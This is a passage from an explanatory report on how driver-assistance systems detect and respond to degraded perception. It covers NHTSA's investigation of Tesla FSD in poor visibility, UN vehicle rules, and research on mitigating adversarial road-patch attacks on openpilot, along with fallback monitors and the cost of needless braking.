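NHTSA, the regulator, has received some of that internal data for Tesla. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies only on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection at the same time. This function is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver.

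NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

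In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A missed vehicle has no confidence score that could fall, and the function that monitors the camera as a whole also failed to warn the driver in time.

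Fog and dust often build up slowly enough for a useful warning. Glare is harder to warn about because a car reaching the top of a hill can face low sun within a second.

Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not the other six. Even in those three, an earlier alert might not have led the driver to brake in time. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

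Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times FSD encountered fog or glare and warned the driver in time, and because NHTSA selected these cases after something had gone wrong. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

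### A red alert that turned yellow

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether Tesla studied its effect on drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

The change seems to have made the alert easier to miss, because without the chime only a driver who happens to look at the screen will notice it.

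Tesla may have had a defensible reason for removing the chime. If false alarms had taught drivers to ignore the alert, a quieter message for mild cases could have kept them paying attention to the louder ones. False alarms do seem to have been a factor, since NHTSA asks separately about changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. But removing the chime doesn't make the detection more accurate. The letter doesn't give the month of the change, so it's unclear how many of the nine crashes happened after it.

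Other requests in the letter go to the subject of confidence and lead time directly. For each driver-facing alert, NHTSA asks for the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert" and whether the driver can swipe it away. It also wants a sequence of time intervals for every condition in which the system hands control back to the driver:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
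- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to the alert
- from the alert to disengagement

With those numbers, one could calculate the lead time in a production car and compare it with drivers' response times.

In the letter, NHTSA also names two versions of the function that detects poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it asks for the size of the training data, the classification threshold, and counts of correct and false detections. This suggests that Tesla's alarm depends on a trained classifier with a threshold, and so has the same trade-off between missed failures and false alarms as the research monitors. For each crash, Tesla must list the visibility alerts on that drive and say which ones the driver could see or hear. Any "non-driver-facing" alert would mean that the software had detected a problem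 without alerting the driver to it.

Drivers learn about a system's limits from the company's public statements as well as from the dashboard. NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 such statements are accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes those statements has less reason to take over in fog, with or without an alert. The agency says the crash reports indicate that drivers may not have known that the system couldn't handle the conditions or that they were responsible for stepping in.

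### Tesla's answers

The answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the confidence threshold and on the alerts before each crash. The August deadline still applied to the explanation for the yellow alert, the time intervals and the classifier's error counts.

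Tesla does not appear to have published any of these answers, and it may never do so. During the preliminary evaluation, it asked NHTSA to keep a submission on reduced visibility confidential because competitors could learn from it how FSD works. For one response, the request covered the entire document, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as ongoing, and there is no sign of a recall or closure since.

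Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November 2026 that list better speed handling in bad weather and less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. If drivers in those profiles look away more, fewer of them will see an alert that appears only on the screen.

### What the rules require

In Europe and other places that apply United Nations vehicle rules, Level 2 systems fall under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has been in force since 22 September 2024 and calls them driver control assistance systems. Its introduction states that they assist the driver within their "system boundaries" and that the driver remains responsible and must permanently monitor the road and the system.

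The regulation has requirements for detecting those boundaries, and governments were still working on the wording in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal from April that would clarify boundary detection and let cars omit requests to put hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h on highway-like roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document from May would amend the paragraph on detecting boundaries again, along with the one on steering support when the car reaches them.

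The two halves of the April proposal conflict, because a driver with no hands on the wheel feels less of what the steering is doing and depends more on the car to report its limits. Norway raised a related concern about an earlier package of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed stricter driver monitoring but thought more hands-off driving could bring these systems too close to automated driving. The working party still adopted the package as a draft.

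A duty to detect boundaries works only if the car can tell when it has reached one. In the Tesla crashes, the cars did so too late or not at all. A regulator can test on a track whether a car responds to dense fog, but it is much harder to test whether the car will detect every faded line or low sun on the road.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards. For example, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification of its driverless Cybercab on the day the first cars went into commercial service (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

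The July letter cites no federal standard for Level 2 alerts that Tesla might have broken. It relies on NHTSA's general power to investigate safety defects, and describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and "warn the driver appropriately". Neither the letter nor the document that opened the engineering analysis specifies how many seconds of warning would be appropriate, at what confidence level a car must alert the driver, or whether an alert needs a sound. NHTSA would have to settle at least some of these questions to show that the cars are defective, and its answers would give other manufacturers a first idea of what the agency expects.

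Until then, outsiders have little information. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that at least twelve EU countries allowed FSD by early December 2026. However, the file behind the Dutch approval is sealed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) adds that Tesla redacted why two of its cars stood still in live freeway lanes before fatal crashes in the United States.

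Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators and consumer groups could use CANDID-LKA for audits, because it needs only a windscreen camera and the messages the car already broadcasts. That would avoid the problem of confidential files. But it would work only for cars whose status outsiders can decode. In the OpenLKA data, that was 16 of the 41 models, none of them a Tesla.

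## Automatic interventions triggered by low confidence

Software can respond to a low confidence score within a frame or two, far sooner than a driver. The mildest response is to keep steering by the lane lines the network detected a moment earlier. The car can also keep further away from the lane lines, slow down, switch to another sensor or model, ask the driver to take over, or stop. Reusing old lane lines does almost no harm if the alarm is false, but the lines soon go out of date. Stopping limits the damage from many kinds of perception error, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

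A request to take over does little against a sudden failure, because most drivers would respond too late. The other interventions have to keep the car in its lane without the driver's help, at least for the first few seconds.

### From the threshold to the brakes

Jiao and colleagues built four responses to low confidence into a 2021 version of openpilot: reusing lane lines, widening margins, running a second network and braking. In every frame, the software compares the overall confidence in the two lane lines with a threshold. If confidence is below the threshold, the software treats this as a sign of heavy noise or an attack and uses a second network, with Monte Carlo dropout, to estimate how far off each lane point could be. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose one.

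The planner then narrows the lane, moving each point of both lines towards the car by that point's total standard deviation. For example, a left line detected 1.80 m away with a standard deviation of 0.18 m moves to 1.62 m. Because uncertainty grows with distance, the shifted lines converge and usually cross ahead, leaving a triangle of road that the system treats as safe. When the planner fits a smooth curve to each shifted line, it gives more weight to points with low data uncertainty, which are mostly the nearest.

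A weighted average of the shifted lines gives a cautious path. The planner mixes this with the path openpilot would have chosen anyway:

desired path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × original path

Here c is the confidence. In the earlier road-patch example, the patch moved the detected lane centre 0.4 m to the left, and openpilot aimed 0.68 m to the left once its scores had fallen. With c = 0.3, the new planner aims

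0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.48 m

to the left. That is better than 0.68 m but still a large error. Narrowing the lane doesn't reduce it, because moving both lines inwards by the same amount leaves their midpoint where it was. The improvement in this example comes entirely from relying less on the predicted path.

The weighted average can also introduce an error of its own, because the pseudocode gives the more certain line the larger weight. If the shifted lines lie 1.6 m to either side of the car and the weights are 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, the average is

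0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.6 = −0.32 m

or 32 cm to the right of the lane centre, although both lines are in the right place. The working code may first convert each line into an estimate of the lane centre, which would remove this bias, but the pseudocode has no such step.

The narrowed lane matters more in the controller, which picks the steering with the lowest total cost. That cost now includes a penalty of e^(−d) for each shifted line, where d is the distance in metres from the car to the line. Suppose the car is 0.5 m to the left of centre. If the left line is 1.80 m from the centre, d is 1.3 m and the penalty is 0.27. If the planner has shifted the line to 1.20 m, d is 0.7 m and the penalty is 0.50. The controller squares these values, so the shift more than triples this part of the cost. A badly distorted desired path could still take the car across the line, because the penalty only discourages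 drift.

Finally, the car brakes at its maximum rate while confidence stays below the threshold, down to a minimum speed. This gives the driver slightly more time but doesn't straighten the car's path, because a slower car follows roughly the same curve at a given steering angle. In the earlier estimate, a car at 20 m/s crossed the lane line 1.4 seconds, or 28 m, after the score fell. At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², it would take 1.63 seconds to cover that distance, giving the driver less than a quarter of a second more.

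### Seven frames against a 96 m patch

The software also caches its perception output from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds. When confidence is low, the planner takes its lane lines from the cached frame with the highest confidence. A car at 20 m/s travels 7 m in that time, while the patch in the simulator was 96 m long and took 4.8 seconds to cross.

In the run the team plotted, the confidence scores fell about 10 m before the patch. At 20 m/s, the last high-confidence frame would therefore drop out of the cache about 3 m before the car reached the patch. From then on, the planner could only pick the best of seven low-confidence frames.

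In a test on recorded highway images, the car deviated less with the cache than without it. Perhaps confidence fluctuated from frame to frame, so the best of the last seven frames was often noticeably better than the latest. But the cache can't guide a car across a patch of this length.

Old lane lines can also hide drift, because they describe the lane as the camera saw it from the car's earlier position. If the car has since moved 10 cm to the left, the old lines still place it where it was, so the controller does not steer back. The pseudocode does not correct for this movement. Over 0.35 seconds the error is small, but it would grow if the lines were cached for longer.

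In principle, a car could follow its last good path across the patch, since that path reaches about 100 m ahead. It would have to track its movement from wheel speeds and rotation sensors. A constant heading error of 0.44° would put it 0.735 m off course after 96 m, enough to leave a highway lane. On a local road, an error of 0.17° would be enough. Reusing old output is therefore best suited to brief disturbances, such as a shadow or a burst of glare.

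### Two apparent misprints

The paper's pseudocode contradicts its text in two places. According to the text, the planner should use the cautious path when confidence drops below the threshold, but the first line of Algorithm 1 returns openpilot's original path in that case. The cautious path would then apply only while the network was confident, and never during an attack that lowers the scores. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text explains the intended rule more than once.

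The other problem is the speed rule. During braking, Algorithm 2 sets the target speed to

min(v − a × Δt, v_min)

where v is the current speed, a the maximum deceleration, Δt the time step and v_min the minimum speed. Take 20 m/s, 3.5 m/s², 0.05 seconds and a minimum of 5 m/s, all chosen for this example. The first term is 19.8 m/s, so the smaller of the two is 5 m/s, and the target drops to the minimum at once. Once the car has slowed to 5 m/s, the first term is the smaller one, so the target keeps falling until the car stands still. With "max" instead of "min", the target falls step by step and stays at 5 m/s, which fits the description of v_min as a minimum speed.

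Code that follows the pseudocode exactly would therefore ignore the cautious path during an attack and brake the car to a stop. The paper plots the car's path but not its speed, so the results don't show which speed rule the experiments used.

### How much the deviation fell

The recorded test used camera images from a straight four-lane highway, and a motion model calculated where the steering would take a car at 20 m/s. With the original openpilot, the attacked car moved more than 1.5 m sideways. The new system reduced this distance by about 66.8%, to roughly 0.5 m, which would keep a car that started in the centre of a highway lane within that lane. Braking did not contribute to this improvement, because the recording fixed the car's speed.

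In the LGSVL simulator, Jiao and colleagues placed patches at 40, 80 and 120 m and allowed the attack to alter between 25% and 100% of their pixels. The largest lateral deviation was 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original openpilot and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the new system, a reduction of 55% to 91%. A car leaves its lane when it deviates by more than 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, so the new system would have kept the car in its lane in every case on a highway, but not in the worst cases on a local road.

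The simulator test combined all the changes, so it can't show how much each contributed. The recorded test suggests that steering accounts for much of the benefit, because its 66.8% reduction, achieved without braking, is within the full system's range. The comparison is rough because the roads and patches differed.

False triggers are a bigger gap in the evidence. Both versions kept the car in the centre of the lane on the unattacked highway recording, but the team did not report how often confidence would fall below the threshold in ordinary driving, such as with worn lane paint or low sun. Each time confidence fell that low, the car would brake as hard as the system allows.

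Current openpilot versions don't steer by lane lines, so a new version of this mitigation would need an uncertainty estimate for the predicted curvature of the path.

### Automatic braking and the simulated driver

Automatic emergency braking reacts to distance and speed, not to confidence. Chen and colleagues tested how well it protects a car whose perception is under attack, alone and together with a driver. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator, at 50 mph behind slower traffic, and wrote the effects of adversarial patches directly into the network's output. In some runs, the vehicle ahead seemed 10 to 38 m further away than it was. In others, the predicted path curvature was off by 3%, and the rest combined both errors.

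The car began braking when the time to collision fell below a limit that depended on speed. At 50 mph, it applied 90% of its braking force at 5.9 seconds, 95% at 3.9 seconds and full force at 2.3 seconds. The simulated driver responded 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible problem. It braked for dangers ahead and steered back if the car came within half a metre of a lane line.

Without any intervention, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented, in about 120 runs per cell. "Command limits" are checks that block extreme acceleration, braking and steering commands.

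| Intervention | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Automatic braking with corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and braking with corrupted data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
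| Backup network | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Automatic braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it used the same corrupted data as the cruise control. A confidence trigger could have a similar weakness, because its confidence score comes from the network under attack.

Automatic braking also prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature, but only because every scenario had a vehicle ahead. The car accelerated towards that vehicle, and the brakes stopped it before it left its lane. On an empty road, the same attack wouldn't trigger the brakes.

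Drivers who reacted faster prevented many more of the accidents caused by false curvature. With no other intervention, a driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 78% of these accidents, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. An alarm that came 1.5 seconds earlier would help a slow driver about as much as reacting 1.5 seconds faster, provided the driver responded to it as quickly as to the later alarm. With the driver, limits and corrupted-data braking all active, cutting road friction by 75%, as on ice, reduced the share of accidents prevented from 47% to 18%.

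Some of the accidents probably were not caused by the attacks, because openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* also found that a separate sensor helps, but by a smaller margin. With a simulated driver and command limits active, automatic braking with an independent camera prevented 51% of hazards, compared with 17% with a shared camera or no automatic braking. The independent system braked in every run, but often too late because the attack changed the car's speed gradually.

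### When safety functions conflict

Under the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver together with automatic braking and command limits prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues blame the order of priority, in which automatic braking overrode the driver even when the danger was to the side and the driver needed to steer.

The paper's table suggests a different cause. With command limits but no automatic braking, the driver prevented 38% of accidents. Adding automatic braking raised the figure to 50% or 52%. The drop from 69% therefore appeared with the limits in place and no automatic braking to override the driver. Perhaps the simulation applied the limits to the driver's braking and steering as well. In a real car, they should restrict only openpilot's commands. Testing the driver with automatic braking but no limits would show whether the two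 conflict.

The backup network shows what can go wrong when a car switches to another model. Chen and colleagues trained it on normal driving to predict the throttle and steering, and gave it sensor data that the attack hadn't touched. A running total S decides when it takes over:

new S = max(0, S + difference − b)

The difference is the gap between the backup's commands and openpilot's, and b is a small allowance for normal disagreement. With illustrative values of 0.3 for a constant difference, 0.1 for b and 2 for the limit on S, S passes the limit after 11 steps, or 0.11 seconds. The switch therefore responds quickly to a lasting disagreement but is little affected by a single odd value.

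In the runs with a false distance, the backup network cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%. But even though the backup had clean data, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs, compared with 17.5% when nothing intervened. A fallback has to drive well enough on its own before a low confidence score can safely activate it.

An older experiment shows a limit of both distance warnings and confidence triggers. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, altered openpilot's throttle, brake and steering commands when a change would be most dangerous. The attack caused a hazard in 1,201 of 1,440 runs. The forward collision warning never activated, because the attack kept the braking command below the level that would have triggered it. The attack changed the commands and not the camera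 image, so there is no reason to think it would have lowered perception confidence either.

The simulated driver prevented none of the steering hazards, which developed in about 1.6 seconds or less. Braking could also create new hazards. For example, a car that stops in the middle of a lane may be hit from behind. In a cruder version of the attack, which commanded the maximum acceleration, the driver's braking prevented the original hazard in 200 of 240 runs but led to a new one in 160. Zhou and colleagues did not include automatic emergency braking.

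### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A system that intervenes at a confidence threshold lets the car drive normally until the score crosses that threshold. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead correct the perception output all the time. They recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states during three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. They then trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, to infer which true states could have produced each perceived one.

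Suppose the perception software places the vehicle ahead at 30 m, and repeated samples from the Bayesian network range from 18 to 34 m. If 18 m is the riskiest possibility, the controller acts as if the gap were 18 m. The Bayesian network receives only the perceived positions and heading, not the camera image or a confidence score, so it can't detect the weather and has to allow for bad-weather errors even on clear days.

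Miao and colleagues tested the correction on 54 combinations of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the simulated car completed all 54 safely. With real perception networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather. With the correction, it completed 33 of the other 45, or 73%, and journeys were only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

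The correction's success depended heavily on the steering method. It rescued all 15 failing combinations with the simplest of the three methods, but only six with another. Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the sampled range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At 20 frames per second, the other 8.8% would be nearly two frames per second. Some steering methods evidently handle those frames much better than others.

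The rule for choosing the riskiest state, as printed in the paper, also has a flaw. Risk is the largest of several terms, including 0.4 divided by the distance to the lane edge and 0.4 divided by the distance to a collision ahead. With both distances in metres, the lane edge is almost always much closer, so its term nearly always determines which state is chosen. Suppose the car could be either 0.8 m from the lane edge on an empty road, or in the centre of its lane and 5 m from a collision. Under the formula, the first state is riskier, at 0.5 against 0.22, so nothing prompts the controller to brake. The safety proof assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones, which is false in this example.

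### Stopping when two models disagree

Comparing two perception models is another way to catch errors without relying on either model's confidence. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one network for camera images and another for laser scans. The monitor compares only objects inside a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance, so that harmless disagreements about distant objects don't keep stopping the car.

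The researchers put a box with a poster of a car on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the laser network detected only scattered points and gave them no label. When the box entered the zone, the monitor flagged the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. Because the monitor responded to the mismatch, it would have worked even if the camera network had assigned full confidence to the truck label.

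A disagreement between two models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The full design has more models and a majority vote, so that the car can ignore a model that disagrees with the rest and keep driving. The test car had only two models, so the safe choice was to stop. A majority vote still fails if most of the models make the same mistake, and if all of them miss the same pedestrian, the system raises no alarm.

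A separate monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. In a test, it flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception network on the recording and repeated the test. The network recognised the person, and the monitor did not flag the scene. This shows that the recording and retraining work, but it indicates little about how well the monitor would handle other unusual scenes, since the network had just trained on this one.

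In Aslam and colleagues' full design, an unfamiliar scene makes the car switch to a simpler method that groups laser points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians, without using a neural network. They have not yet validated this switch. A person lying on the road may not fit a cylinder meant for someone standing, so the fallback could fail in the kind of scene that activates it. Most of the design would also be hard to copy in a Level 2 car with a single front camera.

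### Confidence in the safety argument

Repeated errors could also justify restricting a function for longer than a single incident. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) track confidence in a claim about the system, such as the claim that it detects traffic cones reliably. Such claims form the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

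They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good results and s bad ones, the values are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

If new results were just added to these totals, belief would change far too slowly. If the car then missed ten cones in a row, belief would fall only to 0.952. Herd and colleagues therefore evaluate new results in short windows. Belief rises gradually with windows that contain no violation and falls immediately when a violation occurs.

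In the simulation by Herd and colleagues, a violation means that the detector missed too large a share of the nearby cones. A car on the road can't calculate this share because the true number of cones is unknown outside the simulator. It could instead count low-confidence detections, which Herd and colleagues give as an example of an early indicator. This would bring perception confidence into the safety case, along with all its weaknesses, including the fact that undetected objects get no confidence score.

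The method updates confidence in a claim, but others must decide how to respond. A manufacturer might use it to disable lane centering in roadworks after a series of poor results there, in one car or a whole fleet. The method would be of little use against a road patch that causes a car to leave its lane in about a second.

### The cost of needless braking

Of all these responses, stopping and hard braking do the most harm when nothing is wrong. The danger depends on how much speed the car loses and how quickly the driver behind reacts. If that driver brakes equally hard but later, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by

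speed lost × delay

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, the front car brakes needlessly at 3.5 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.1 seconds to respond. Braking for half a second slows the front car by 1.75 m/s and shortens the gap by 1.9 m. Braking for two seconds slows it by 7 m/s and shortens the gap by 7.7 m. Braking to a complete stop would shorten the gap by 22 m, so the vehicles collide. If the driver behind took 2 seconds to respond, two seconds of braking would shorten the gap by 14 m, leaving 6 m.

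The three-frame rule in the earlier example produced about nine false alarms an hour. Drivers might ignore a symbol that appeared that often, but hardly anyone would keep using a system that braked hard each time.

Needless braking can become a problem even when it rarely leads to crashes, as an investigation of Tesla shows. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA had 300 reports of unexpected deceleration in Model 3 and Model Y cars when it opened the case. Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time NHTSA closed the case on 2 July.

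NHTSA concluded that the hazard to drivers was low. The braking did not change the cars' position in the lane, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Reuters does not link the braking to confidence monitoring, so the case can't be used to estimate how often such a system would trigger falsely. It suggests that drivers will complain about braking they can't explain, even when it is fairly harmless. The falling number of reports doesn't show whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real hazards.

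One way to limit the harm from needless braking is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a small drop in confidence, the car could stop accelerating and leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. After a larger drop, it could brake gently, and brake hard only if a separate sensor also detects danger. Two seconds of needless braking at 1 m/s² would shorten the gap in the example above by only 2.2 m.

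Gentle braking would suit fog or fading paint, where the car has many seconds to slow down. It would achieve almost nothing against a strong road patch, because braking at 1 m/s² would only increase the time before the car crosses the lane line from 1.4 to 1.45 seconds. To stay in the lane without braking hard, the car would therefore have to correct its steering, which requires a lane estimate that the patch has not distorted.
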